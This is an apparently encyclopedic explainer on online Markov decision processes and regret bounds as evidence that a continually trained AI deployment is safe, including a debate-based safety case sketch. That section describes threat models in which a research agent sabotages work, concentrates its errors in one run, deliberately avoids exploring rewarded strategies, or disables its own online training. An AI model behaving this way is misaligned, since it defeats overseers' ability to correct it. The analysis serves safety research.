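# Online Markov decision processes with adversarial losses as a model of AI deployment

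## What is an online Markov decision process, and what does regret measure in one?

An online Markov decision process (online MDP) is a mathematical model of a learner that acts repeatedly, with each action moving it from one state to another, much as a move in a board game changes the position. The learner also incurs a loss at every step, and the way the loss is set may change arbitrarily from one step to the next. Nobody can guarantee a small total loss under such conditions, but computer scientists can prove that some learners come close to the total loss of the best fixed rule of behaviour, the one a person would pick after seeing every loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of that fixed rule.

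An AI system that keeps learning after its release faces a similar problem. Its actions, such as answering requests or editing files, affect the situations it faces later, and its users don't judge those actions by a fixed rule. For this reason, some AI safety researchers have proposed using regret bounds as part of an argument that such a system is safe to deploy.

### States, actions and losses

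*Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, illustrates the model with a long road trip. The roads stay the same, but the traffic keeps changing, and the driver hears about it on the radio. At each junction the driver chooses a road, faces some delay on it, and has to plan the next stretch from wherever it leads.

This example contains all the parts of the model. A *state* is everything that affects what happens next, which here is the driver's position. An *action* is what the learner does in a state, such as taking the left fork. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *dynamics*, or transition function, are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action; on the road trip, the map determines them. The *loss* $\ell_t(s,a)$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how bad action $a$ was in state $s$ at step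 $t$, which for the driver means delay. Many papers use rewards instead, and a reward of $r$ is equivalent to a loss of $1-r$.

Only the loss carries the subscript $t$. In the basic model the dynamics stay fixed and the learner knows them, while the losses may do anything. Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009), in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, set out a single step in roughly this order:

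1. An adversary sets the loss of every action in every state.
2. The learner sees the current state.
3. The learner chooses an action and pays its loss.
4. The learner receives feedback about the losses of that step.
5. The dynamics produce the next state.

The adversary need not be a person or hostile. *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback* (Neu, György and colleagues) divides the environment into a part that the learner's actions control and a part that changes independently of them and may be extremely complicated. Whatever a modeller can describe goes into the first part, and the rest enters only through the losses. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) gives the standard example of stock control, in which a shop manager decides how many items to order, given the number in store. The manager may have a good model of demand but none of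 prices and storage costs, which outside forces influence.

Most of the theory concerns an *oblivious adversary*, an opponent that fixes the whole sequence of losses in advance. The sequence may be the worst possible one for the learner, but it cannot change in response to what the learner does. Yu and colleagues give two reasons for taking this case seriously. Some of the forces that affect a learner do not depend on what it does, and where many agents act at once, as in commodity markets or road traffic, a single agent has little effect on the outcome.

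Models also differ in what the learner finds out at the fourth step. With *full information* it sees the loss of every action in every state, including states it was nowhere near. The driver with a radio is close to this. With *bandit feedback* it sees only the loss of the action it took, like a driver with no radio who knows only the jams she has sat in. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler learns nothing about the machines she leaves alone.)

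Online Markov decision processes also differ in whether the state resets. In a continuing process, the learner runs for $T$ steps without a reset, and each state follows from the last. In an episodic process, the learner runs for $K$ *episodes*, which are sessions of fixed length $H$. The state returns to a common starting point after each episode, so damage cannot outlast the episode in which it occurred.

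### Between expert advice and reinforcement learning

The online MDP combines two older problems. In *prediction with expert advice*, which Yu and colleagues trace back to Hannan in the 1950s, a learner chooses one of several experts in each round and incurs that expert's loss. The losses can be completely arbitrary, but there is no state, so earlier choices do not affect the losses available later. In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, past actions determine the current state, but theorists usually assume that the loss function is fixed, and the learner must discover it and plan ahead. Even-Dar and colleagues describe the expert problem as backward-looking and reinforcement learning as forward-looking, and see a tension between the two aims.

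An online MDP with a single state is the expert problem, as Neu and colleagues point out, and one whose losses never change is an ordinary Markov decision process.

A standard expert algorithm that treats every policy as an expert faces two obstacles in the combined problem. The first is that there are too many policies, since $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions give $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic ones. For example, ten files that can each be in good or bad order make 1,024 states, and two actions in each state give $2^{1024}$ policies, a number with 309 digits. The second, more fundamental obstacle is that a learner that switches to a good policy today does not get the loss that policy would have had by now, because the learner starts from the state its own earlier actions produced. Even-Dar and colleagues address both obstacles with MDP-E, an algorithm that runs a small expert algorithm in every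 state and changes its policy slowly.

### Regret and what "sublinear" means

Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the learner's state and action at step $t$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $s_t^{\pi}$ and $a_t^{\pi}$ be the state and action that would have occurred at step $t$ if $\pi$ had been in charge from the first step. The regret after $T$ steps is

$$R_T \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(s_t,a_t)\right]\;-\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(s_t^{\pi},a_t^{\pi})\right].$$

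The left-hand term is the learner's expected total loss, and the right-hand term is that of the *comparator*, the fixed policy the learner is judged against in hindsight. Both expectations average over randomness in the dynamics and any randomness in the choice of actions. In the episodic version, the learner and the comparator both return to the same starting point at the beginning of each episode.

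A policy that could change at every step, with full knowledge of the losses to come, would usually do better than any fixed one. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) excludes it as an unfair comparator, since no learner that discovers the losses as it goes could keep up. For example, suppose there are two actions and no state, and before the start the adversary tosses a fair coin for each of 10,000 steps to decide which action has loss 1 and which has loss 0. Every learner has an expected total loss of 5,000, while someone who knew the losses in advance could choose actions with a total loss of 0. The better of the two fixed actions has a total loss of about 4,960 on average, so the learner's expected regret against it is only about 40. Neu and colleagues also extend their results to comparators that may switch policy a limited number of times.

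Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per step, $R_T/T$, goes to zero. The learner's average loss then approaches or beats that of the best fixed policy. Many regret bounds for online MDPs grow like $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the regret were exactly $\sqrt{T}$, it would be 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. If the regret were instead linear, say $0.05\,T$, the learner would do worse than the best fixed policy by 0.05 per step on average, however long it ran.

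The constant in front of $\sqrt{T}$ matters too. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed $T$, and a bound of $50\sqrt{T}$ is uninformative until $T$ passes 2,500. Regret is also a difference, so it can be small even when the total loss is high. If every available policy loses 0.9 per step, a learner with zero regret also loses 0.9 per step.

### A coding agent as an online MDP

An example deployment is a coding agent that handles one task after another in the same repository, the folder of files that makes up a software project. In *Where Should Learning Live*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) use a persistent workspace of this kind to motivate their analysis of regret. The parts of the model correspond to parts of the deployment as follows.

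| Model | Coding agent in a persistent repository | Simplified example |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One task from the user | One task |
| State | The files, tests and notes left behind by earlier tasks | Clean or Tangled |
| Action | The edit that the agent makes | Careful or hasty |
| Policy | The agent's tendencies, given what it finds | For instance, "always careful" |
| Dynamics | How an edit changes the repository | A repair succeeds with probability $p$ |
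| Loss | The user's verdict, from 0 (good) to 1 (useless) | 0 in Clean, 1 in Tangled, plus a changing cost |
| Adversary | Whatever shifts the user's needs and standards | A schedule of costs |
| Episode | A session that begins with a fresh copy of the files | A return to Clean after $H$ tasks |

The user's request fits this model a little awkwardly because it is split between the state and the loss. Whatever the agent can read before it acts is part of the state, so the dynamics must also describe how the next request arises. Any part of the user's wishes that the agent cannot see is represented in the loss. The simplified example can safely ignore this distinction.

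In that example the repository starts Clean, with a loss of 0, but can become Tangled, with a loss of 1. When it is Clean, a careful edit keeps it Clean and a hasty edit makes it Tangled. When it is Tangled, a careful edit makes it Clean with probability $p$ and a hasty edit leaves it Tangled. An adversary may add a loss $c_t(a)$, which changes over time, to either action. For example, careful edits might annoy the user in the week of a deadline, and hasty ones in the week of an audit. The sum of the two losses is capped at 1, so the added loss matters only while the repository is Clean.

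The loss at each step depends on the state of the repository when the step begins, so the loss from a hasty edit to a Clean repository doesn't appear until the next task.

If we ignore the extra losses and the agent is hasty at the first step and careful afterwards, the repository is Tangled at step 2, still Tangled at step 3 with probability $1-p$, at step 4 with probability $(1-p)^2$, and so on. The expected loss is the sum of these probabilities, which is at most $1/p$. The policy "always careful" has zero loss, so this sum is also the regret. With $p = 0.1$, the single hasty edit causes a regret of about 10, or 0.01 per task over 1,000 tasks. With $p = 0$, the repository never recovers and the regret is 999. If the 1,000 tasks come in sessions of ten, each starting from Clean, one hasty edit causes a regret of at most 9, even with $p = 0$.

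### Own-history regret and realised-state regret

The regret in the formula above is *own-history regret*: the learner's total loss minus what the comparator would have incurred on the states its own actions would have led to. There is another way to keep score, and it is easier to compute from a log. One takes the states that the learner actually visited and asks how much a different choice of actions in those same states would have saved:

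$$R_T^{\text{real}} \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(s_t,a_t)\;-\;\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\big(s_t,\pi(s_t)\big).$$

This is *realised-state regret*, often called external regret. Here $\pi$ need only range over rules that pick one definite action for each state. It differs from own-history regret only in using $s_t$ instead of $s_t^{\pi}$, so the comparator is evaluated in the learner's states, including any damage the learner has done to them.

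Realised-state regret and own-history regret can differ by as much as the model allows. If $p = 0$, there are no extra costs, and the learner is hasty at the first step, its total loss is $T-1$ whatever it does afterwards. Its realised-state regret is zero, because the edit at step 1 incurred no loss and careful and hasty edits incur the same loss in a Tangled repository. Its own-history regret against "always careful", which would have kept the repository Clean throughout, is $T-1$. Kim and colleagues prove the general point with a construction of this form.

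The two measures can rank learners in opposite order, even if the loss stays constant. In one example, $p$ is still 0, $T$ is 1,000, and each careful edit has a loss of 0.2 because it takes longer.

| Learner | Total loss | Realised-state regret | Own-history regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Always hasty | 999 | 0 | 799 |

The careful agent is always in the Clean state, where a hasty edit would have reduced its loss by 0.2 each time. Realised-state regret counts that saving but not the later losses from the ruined repository. The hasty agent has low realised-state regret because it has made every alternative as bad as its own behaviour. Training or selecting agents for low realised-state regret would therefore favour the hasty agent here, even though its loss is nearly five times as high.

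Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, found the same weakness in problems that have no explicit state but do have an opponent that remembers past actions. In their example, the learner loses 1 at every later step if its first action was a particular one, and 0 otherwise. After the first round, every action has the same loss, so the usual regret is zero, even though a different first action might have avoided the whole loss. As they see it, the usual definition describes a situation that cannot occur, in which the opponent reacts to the learner's real actions while the learner secretly plays others. An algorithm could even achieve low regret by increasing the losses of the actions it is compared with. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation of external regret once the opponent adapts. Arora and colleagues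 proposed scoring the comparator on the losses its own actions would have provoked, and called the result *policy regret*.

The theorems about online MDPs combine the two definitions, bounding own-history regret with respect to the state but not the losses. Even-Dar and colleagues, Neu and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all let the comparator move through its own states, so a learner that tangles the repository does not reduce its regret by making the alternatives worse. Their theorems also require the effect of the past to fade quickly enough, which rules out $p = 0$. Although the comparator has its own states, it faces the same sequence of losses $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots, \ell_T$ as the learner. This is harmless under an oblivious adversary, since the sequence would have been the same whatever anyone did.

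The same formula can mislead if the losses do respond to the agent's actions. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu, 2019) lets the adversary look at past states and actions, but still defines regret using the same sequence of rewards for the learner and the comparator. Suppose that $p = 1$, so that a careful edit always repairs the damage, and that one hasty edit at the first step makes the user permanently stricter, which adds 0.5 to the loss of every later edit. An agent that makes this hasty edit and is careful from then on loses 500 over 1,000 tasks. On the same sequence of losses, "always careful" loses 499.5, so the regret is 0.5. If the agent had actually been careful from the start, the user would never have become stricter and the loss would have been zero.

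A modeller can sometimes repair this by moving the user's attitude into the state, where the comparator gets its own history. This makes the state space larger, sometimes much larger. If the user's reaction may depend on the exact sequence of the last 20 edits, each careful or hasty, the state must distinguish $2^{20}$ sequences, more than a million. Leaving the reaction in the losses doesn't avoid the problem, because Yu and colleagues show that once there is a state, no learner can guarantee vanishing average regret against an opponent that is free to respond.

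## Why would a regret bound be evidence that a deployed AI is safe?

Before a release, developers can test an AI system only in situations they think of, and good behaviour there may not carry over to situations that come up later. A regret bound avoids this problem because it holds for every sequence of losses, including those nobody foresaw. If the developers keep training the system on the decisions it faces in deployment, it may behave badly for a while after each change in its circumstances, but the bound limits the total loss from adapting. That loss matters little if a few bad decisions can't do much harm and the deployment lasts long enough.

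Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument explicit in 2021 and called deployments of this kind *low-stakes*. The condition is demanding because even all the world's AI systems together must be unable to seize resources or corrupt the training process before retraining changes their behaviour. Low stakes also don't make up for a bad objective. Christiano points out that a world full of safeguards could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Regret is only as informative as the losses it adds up, and choosing those losses is the main problem the argument leaves open.

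### The low-stakes argument

The argument compares the AI with an aligned model, meaning one of similar ability that acts as people intend. It uses utility, where more is better, and the following quantities:

- $U_t(y)$ is the expected utility if the AI outputs $y$ at step $t$ and every later decision is an aligned one.
- $\rho$ is the largest possible difference in $U_t$ between two outputs at the same step.
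- $k$, the latency, is the number of decisions that pass before the developers have retrained the AI on a given decision.

The goal is for the AI's total utility to be within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$ of the aligned model's, where the $O$ hides a constant factor. The product $\rho k$ is roughly the most damage the AI can do before retraining corrects it.

Christiano derives the bound for $k=1$ and expects larger values to work in much the same way. Let $y_t$ be the AI's output at step $t$ and $y_t^*$ the output the aligned model would give in the same situation. Aligned decisions throughout would yield $U_1(y_1^*)$, and the AI's actual decisions yield $U_T(y_T)$, so the regret is the difference between the two. Now suppose that the AI outputs $y_t$ and all later decisions are aligned. The next decision is then $y_{t+1}^*$, so on average $U_t(y_t)=U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. This lets us split the regret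 into one term per step, with everything in between cancelling:

$$U_1(y_1^*)-U_T(y_T)\;=\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\,\big].$$

The repository example illustrates the sum. Suppose again that the chance of a successful repair is $p=0.1$, with no extra losses and "always careful" as the aligned policy. An agent makes hasty edits on the first three tasks and careful ones from then on. As before, the first hasty edit adds 10 to the expected loss, compared with a careful one. The second and third add only 1 each, because each delays the repair by one task. The sum is therefore 12. Counting the losses directly also gives 12, with 1 on task 2, 1 on task 3, and an expected 10 from task 4 onwards. In this example $\rho$ is 10.

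Like realised-state regret, each term in the sum compares two actions in a state that the AI reached. But the sum also accounts for damage to the repository, because $U_t$ includes the later consequences of each action. If the developers trained the agent only on the user's verdict on each task, the agent could again have low regret and still ruin the repository.

Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that only become known years later. The fallback is to do as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation. This gives up the guarantee for every possible sequence, which was much of the appeal of a regret bound.

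### Gradient descent and the missing convexity

The per-step differences now have to be small in total. Christiano appeals to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which changes a model's parameters a little at a time in the direction that reduces the loss. Let $w_t$ be the parameters at step $t$, $f_t$ the loss derived from $U_t$, and $g_t$ its gradient at $w_t$. Each update is $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta g_t$, with step size $\eta$. If $f_t$ is convex, meaning that its graph never drops below any of its tangents, then for any fixed parameters $w^*$

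$$f_t(w_t)-f_t(w^*)\;\le\; g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*).$$

Whenever the right-hand side is large, the update moves the parameters closer to $w^*$, and they can only come closer by the distance $D$ that separated them at the start. If no gradient is longer than $G$, adding up the steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(w_t)-f_t(w^*)\big]\;\le\;\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta\,G^2T}{2},$$

which equals $DG\sqrt{T}$ for the best choice of $\eta$. The gradients grow in proportion to the stakes, and that is how $\rho$ gets into the bound. Nothing in the calculation requires an oblivious adversary, so the losses may depend on what the AI did earlier.

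The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the first inequality, which the proof depends on, can fail. Christiano gives several reasons for expecting similar behaviour anyway. Imperfect training hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparator is the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one of equal ability. The experiments Christiano knew of were also broadly consistent with the theory.

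These reasons support an expectation, but they leave much unproved. A comparison with the best model that training can find is reassuring only if that model is aligned, and that depends on the alignment method, which the argument takes as given. The standard bound also compares the learner with one fixed $w^*$, whereas the aligned counterpart of a model that keeps improving has to improve as well. Christiano suggests either extending the bound to comparators that improve or settling for the most capable aligned model at the end of training, but proves neither version.

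The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the same reservation about convergence in general. In its May 2025 research agenda, it notes that learning theory can establish convergence to a near-optimum only if everything is convex, and it looks to newer theories that are closer to real neural networks.

Even if the bound holds, it can take many tasks to become useful. With a constant factor of 1, $\rho=10$ and $k=1$, the regret after a million tasks is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per task. If retraining lags by 100 tasks, the bound rises to a million, or 1 per task, which is uninformative.

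### A safety case that relies on online training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one that includes the low-stakes argument. It concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

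The agent works in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, let it run for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. Then they reset the datacentre. A separate copy of the model advises the developers but cannot run code, and would need its own safety case.

People may be unable to judge such an agent's work directly, so the training signal comes from *debate*. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides the outcome, and both receive rewards accordingly. In the version that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one system breaks the argument for its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns probabilities to them. The hope is that honest answers are the winning strategy. The case then rests on four claims:

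1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game about as well as they can.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level $\varepsilon$ during deployment.
4. An agent with error rate $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The third claim introduces regret. Debate continues during deployment and covers every action, asking for example whether it is the right next step for the research, and the developers retrain the model every $k$ steps. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a continuous version of the overall claim could be a regret bound of $O(\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\varepsilon' T)$. The second term is linear in $T$, so the bound on average regret no longer goes to zero. With $\rho=10$ and $\varepsilon'=0.01$, this term adds 0.1 per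 step, and with $k=1$ it is the larger term after the first 10,000 steps. A better online learner cannot remove it, because it comes from errors in the training signal.

The sketch's argument for the fourth claim assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and depends on how many bad actions, $Z$, a successful sabotage would take. Suppose that $Z$ is 50 and that each run of the datacentre has 1,000 actions, of which 1% are bad. The agent then takes 10 bad actions per run on average, and the reset prevents them from adding up across runs. But because 1% is an average, it allows 1,000 bad actions over 100 runs, enough to fill one entire run if the agent can choose when to misbehave. Retraining would prevent sabotage in such a run only if it came before the fiftieth bad action. UK AISI acknowledges in its agenda that learning theory treats failures as random draws, while the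 worst case for safety is a capable model that controls where they occur.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They regard the lack of *exploration guarantees* as a major gap. A model could deliberately avoid trying some highly rewarded strategies so that training never reinforces them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Such a model would also undermine the low-stakes argument, which assumes that the AI sometimes acts at random to explore. The safety case may also need evidence that the agent won't tamper with the deployment, for example by disabling its own online training. Marie_DB, writing online as one of the team behind the sketch, agreed with a critic that the low-stakes claim is its weakest part.

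UK AISI's later *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems for outside researchers, notes that online training gives only an average-case bound, so single errors can still occur. It asks whether developers could apply something like online training to candidate actions before the AI carries any of them out. Buhl and colleagues had already raised this idea as a way to reduce regret further, by generating many candidates for each action. *Learning Theory* also asks whether a system that may decline to answer can still have bounded regret. Abstaining avoids some errors, but the overseer then learns nothing from the hardest inputs.

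### How errors compound when they change later inputs

The sketch needs online training, not just a good test result before release, because an error rate is specific to the distribution of inputs on which it was measured. A mistake may put the agent in a state that the test never covered, where it makes mistakes more often.

In *imitation learning*, a learner copies an expert's decisions. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the learner to predict what the expert did in the states that the expert visited. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such a learner's errors can compound, giving a regret bound that grows with the square of the task's length. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's states, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, then over $H$ steps it can lose up to $\varepsilon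 H^2$ more than the expert. The bound is quadratic because the learner has $H$ opportunities to make a first mistake, which can then spoil up to $H$ steps.

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=100$, the bound is 100, which is also the largest possible loss. A learner that agrees with the expert 99% of the time therefore has no guarantee over 100 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) makes this maximum explicit by capping its version of the bound at $H$. The worst case occurs if the learner always makes a mistake at the first step, cannot recover, and never makes a mistake in any later state that the expert visits. Its average error rate on the expert's states is then 1 in 100, but its total loss is 100.

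Less extreme cases fall in between. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction. The formula for this example gives about 29 expected mistakes. The other figures in the table follow from the definitions.

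| Effect of a mistake, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=100$ | Expected extra loss |
|---|---|
| It affects only its own step | 1 |
| It costs at most 10 in total, with $\varepsilon$ measured on the learner's own states | At most 10 |
| It makes later predictions wrong until another mistake reverses it | About 29 |
| It is permanent, and equally likely at every step until it happens | About 37 |
| It is permanent, and certain at the first step | 100 |

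The second row is an instance of the better bound that Ross and colleagues prove. This bound requires a small error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states that the *learner* visits. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then the learner loses at most $u\varepsilon H$ more than the expert. In our example $\varepsilon H = 1$, so the bound is 1 if a mistake spoils a single step and 100 if a mistake is permanent. The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. Ross and colleagues note that $u$ stays small when the expert's behaviour makes the process mix rapidly, a condition that also appears in the proofs for online MDPs.

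Their proof uses the same telescoping sum as the low-stakes argument. They hand control to the expert one step earlier each time and add up the differences. The expert corresponds to Christiano's aligned model, and $u$ corresponds to $\rho$. The term $\rho\varepsilon' T$ in the safety case therefore corresponds to $u\varepsilon H$, and the term $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ can be read as the additional loss from learning on the AI's own states.

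Ross and colleagues obtain a low error rate on those states with an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. The training problem keeps changing because each new policy leads to different states. A regret bound guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an error rate on its own states close to that of the best single policy in hindsight on all the data. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex. It also doesn't guarantee that the best policy is good, so $\varepsilon$ will be high if no available policy does well on the messy states.

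DAgger as described counts disagreements with the expert, whether or not they matter. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) replaces that count with the cost-to-go, the total future loss that follows from an action. Among imitation learning methods, this is the closest to training on $U_t$.

Later theory has qualified the contrast between $H^2$ and $H$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the penalty comes from training on a simple count of mistakes. With the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models, the bound on behaviour cloning's loss grows only in proportion to $H$ for a given number of demonstrations. This holds if the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same policy at every step and can represent the expert's policy. If the expert acts randomly, the bound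 can again grow with $H^2$.

Imitation can go much worse when the learner cannot represent the expert, as when a small model copies a more powerful one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure error by the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences. Even if some available model has an error of only 0.0001, next-token prediction can pick one whose error is larger by a factor of order $H$, or around 0.01 for 100 steps. Every training objective that adds up step-by-step losses has a worst case of this kind, including those in online imitation learning, so correcting the learner on its own states does not solve the problem in general. For the low-stakes argument, the corresponding risk is that training cannot reach any aligned model.

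### Compounding error in coding agents

Recent experiments show that language models drift this way in practice. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared coding agents with the stronger model the agents had learned to imitate. They ran each model 50 times on 10 software problems, converted each run's history at every turn into a list of numbers, and measured how far apart the two models' histories were. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

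They also tried a partial form of correction, in which the student begins a task and the expert takes over at a random turn. The 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software bugs. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%, while training on 961 corrected runs and 961 complete ones raised it to 39.0%. The improvement came from the expert's part of the corrected runs, and almost all of it disappeared when the student also learned from its own turns.

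In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm. They switched randomly between letting the teacher and the student act, reduced the teacher's share over time, and had the teacher label every state. On the same benchmark, a student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the problems, compared with 22.9% after training on the teacher's runs alone. A student with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%. When the smaller student was trained on the teacher's runs alone, its divergence from the teacher on states the student reached fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then gradually rose to 0.126. With the teacher's corrections, it stayed near 0.10.

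These results support the idea that training should cover the states an agent creates. They don't test whether losses grow like $H$ or $H^2$, and a student whose history differs from the expert's hasn't necessarily done worse. Both experiments also depended on a stronger model that could act well in the student's states. An AI that is better at its work than any available teacher would need another source of corrections, which in the safety case of Buhl and colleagues is debate.

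## How does a learner keep regret low when its actions change what it sees next?

The coding agents in those experiments had a teacher who could show them the right action. The learner in an online MDP receives only losses, and an action's loss doesn't include its effect on later states. MDP-E, the algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues, therefore evaluates each action by its long-run consequences. It also changes its policy slowly, so that the distribution of states it visits stays close to the one its current policy would produce in the long run. Its average regret over $T$ steps then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, as in the expert problem without states. The constant factor depends on how quickly the influence of past states fades, and it can be very large.

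### An expert algorithm in every state

A standard algorithm for the expert problem keeps a weight for each expert and lowers it in proportion to the expert's losses. MDP-E runs a separate copy of such an algorithm in every state, with the actions as its experts. The repository needs two copies, one for Clean and one for Tangled, and each keeps one weight for careful edits and one for hasty edits. In general, MDP-E keeps $|S||A|$ weights, far fewer than one for every policy.

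The immediate loss would be the wrong thing to feed these copies, because it misses the damage that a hasty edit does to later tasks. MDP-E therefore uses a long-run value, $Q$. Let $\pi_t$ be the learner's policy at step $t$, and let $L_t(\pi)$ be the average loss per step that a policy $\pi$ would have in the long run if the losses stayed at $\ell_t$ forever. Then

$$Q_t(s,a)\;=\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\big(\ell_t(s_i,a_i)-L_t(\pi_t)\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right],$$

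where the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi_t$ from then on. This is the total extra loss that results from the action, compared with the policy's own long-run average. Without subtracting the average, the sum would usually be infinite.

Each step of MDP-E goes as follows:

1. The copies each supply probabilities for the actions in their own state, and together these make up $\pi_t$.
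2. The learner acts in its current state according to $\pi_t$.
3. The learner sees the loss of every action in every state.
4. It computes $Q_t(s,a)$ for every state and action.
5. In every state, it multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{-\eta Q_t(s,a)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly the policy reacts to a single step.

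The fourth item on the list is where the algorithm needs to know the dynamics. Writing $V_t(s)$ for the average of $Q_t(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi_t$ takes in $s$, the learner finds $Q_t$ by solving the equations

$$Q_t(s,a)\;=\;\ell_t(s,a)-L_t(\pi_t)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_t(s'),$$

which contain the transition probabilities $P$. For the repository with ten files and 1,024 states, the learner has to compute 2,048 values after every task.

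In the Clean/Tangled example with $p=0.1$ and no extra costs, the $Q$ values depend strongly on the agent's current policy. If the policy is "always careful", a hasty edit to a Clean repository has a $Q$ that is 10 higher than a careful one, because the repair takes ten tasks on average. If the policy is "always hasty", the difference is only 1, because a careful edit protects the repository for a single task before the next edit makes it Tangled.

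### The performance-difference lemma

The proof has to connect these separate copies to the regret of the whole policy. For any fixed policy $\pi$, let $d_\pi$ be its *stationary distribution*, which gives the fraction of time that $\pi$ spends in each state in the long run. Suppose we average the equations for $Q_t$ over the states in $d_\pi$ and the actions of $\pi$. If the current state has distribution $d_\pi$ and the learner follows $\pi$, the next state has distribution $d_\pi$ too, so the last term becomes the average of $V_t$ over $d_\pi$. Rearranging gives the performance-difference lemma:

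$$L_t(\pi_t)-L_t(\pi)\;=\;\sum_s d_\pi(s)\Big[V_t(s)-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_t(s,a)\Big].$$

For example, suppose the learner is always hasty and the comparator is always careful. The comparator spends all its time in Clean, where $Q$ is 1 higher for the learner's hasty edit than for a careful one. The lemma therefore gives a difference of 1, which matches the long-run average losses of 1 for the learner and 0 for the comparator.

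The weights $d_\pi(s)$ do not change over time, so when we sum the lemma over all $T$ steps, each state's weight multiplies the sum of its bracket over time. That sum is the regret of the copy in that state, with the values $Q_t$ as its losses. The total is a weighted average of these regrets and cannot exceed the largest of them, so the number of states does not appear in the bound.

This step relies on full information. The comparator may spend most of its time in states that the learner hardly ever visits, and the copies in those states also need low regret, so MDP-E updates every copy at every step, whichever state the learner is in. If the learner has to visit states to learn about them, the number of states reappears in the regret bound. For a problem with fixed losses and unknown dynamics, *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration* (Ortner, 2019) proves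 a regret bound that grows with $\sqrt{|S|}$, which is a factor of 32 for 1,024 states.

### Mixing and the size of Q

The regret of an expert algorithm is proportional to the range of its losses, so the proof also needs a limit on $Q$. This is the first place where it uses mixing. The *mixing time* $\tau$ is the smallest number such that, for every policy $\pi$ and any two distributions $d$ and $d'$ over the states,

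$$\|dP_\pi-d'P_\pi\|_1\;\le\;e^{-1/\tau}\,\|d-d'\|_1 .$$

Here $dP_\pi$ is the distribution one step later if the learner follows $\pi$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all states. The influence of the starting state therefore shrinks by a factor of at least $e\approx2.7$ every $\tau$ steps.

After $i$ steps under a fixed policy, the distribution over states is within $2e^{-i/\tau}$ of the stationary one, and the expected loss is at least that close to its long-run average. These differences add up to at most about $2\tau$. The first action, which may deviate from the policy, can add 1 more. Even-Dar and colleagues assume that $\tau\ge1$, so they bound the total by $3\tau$.

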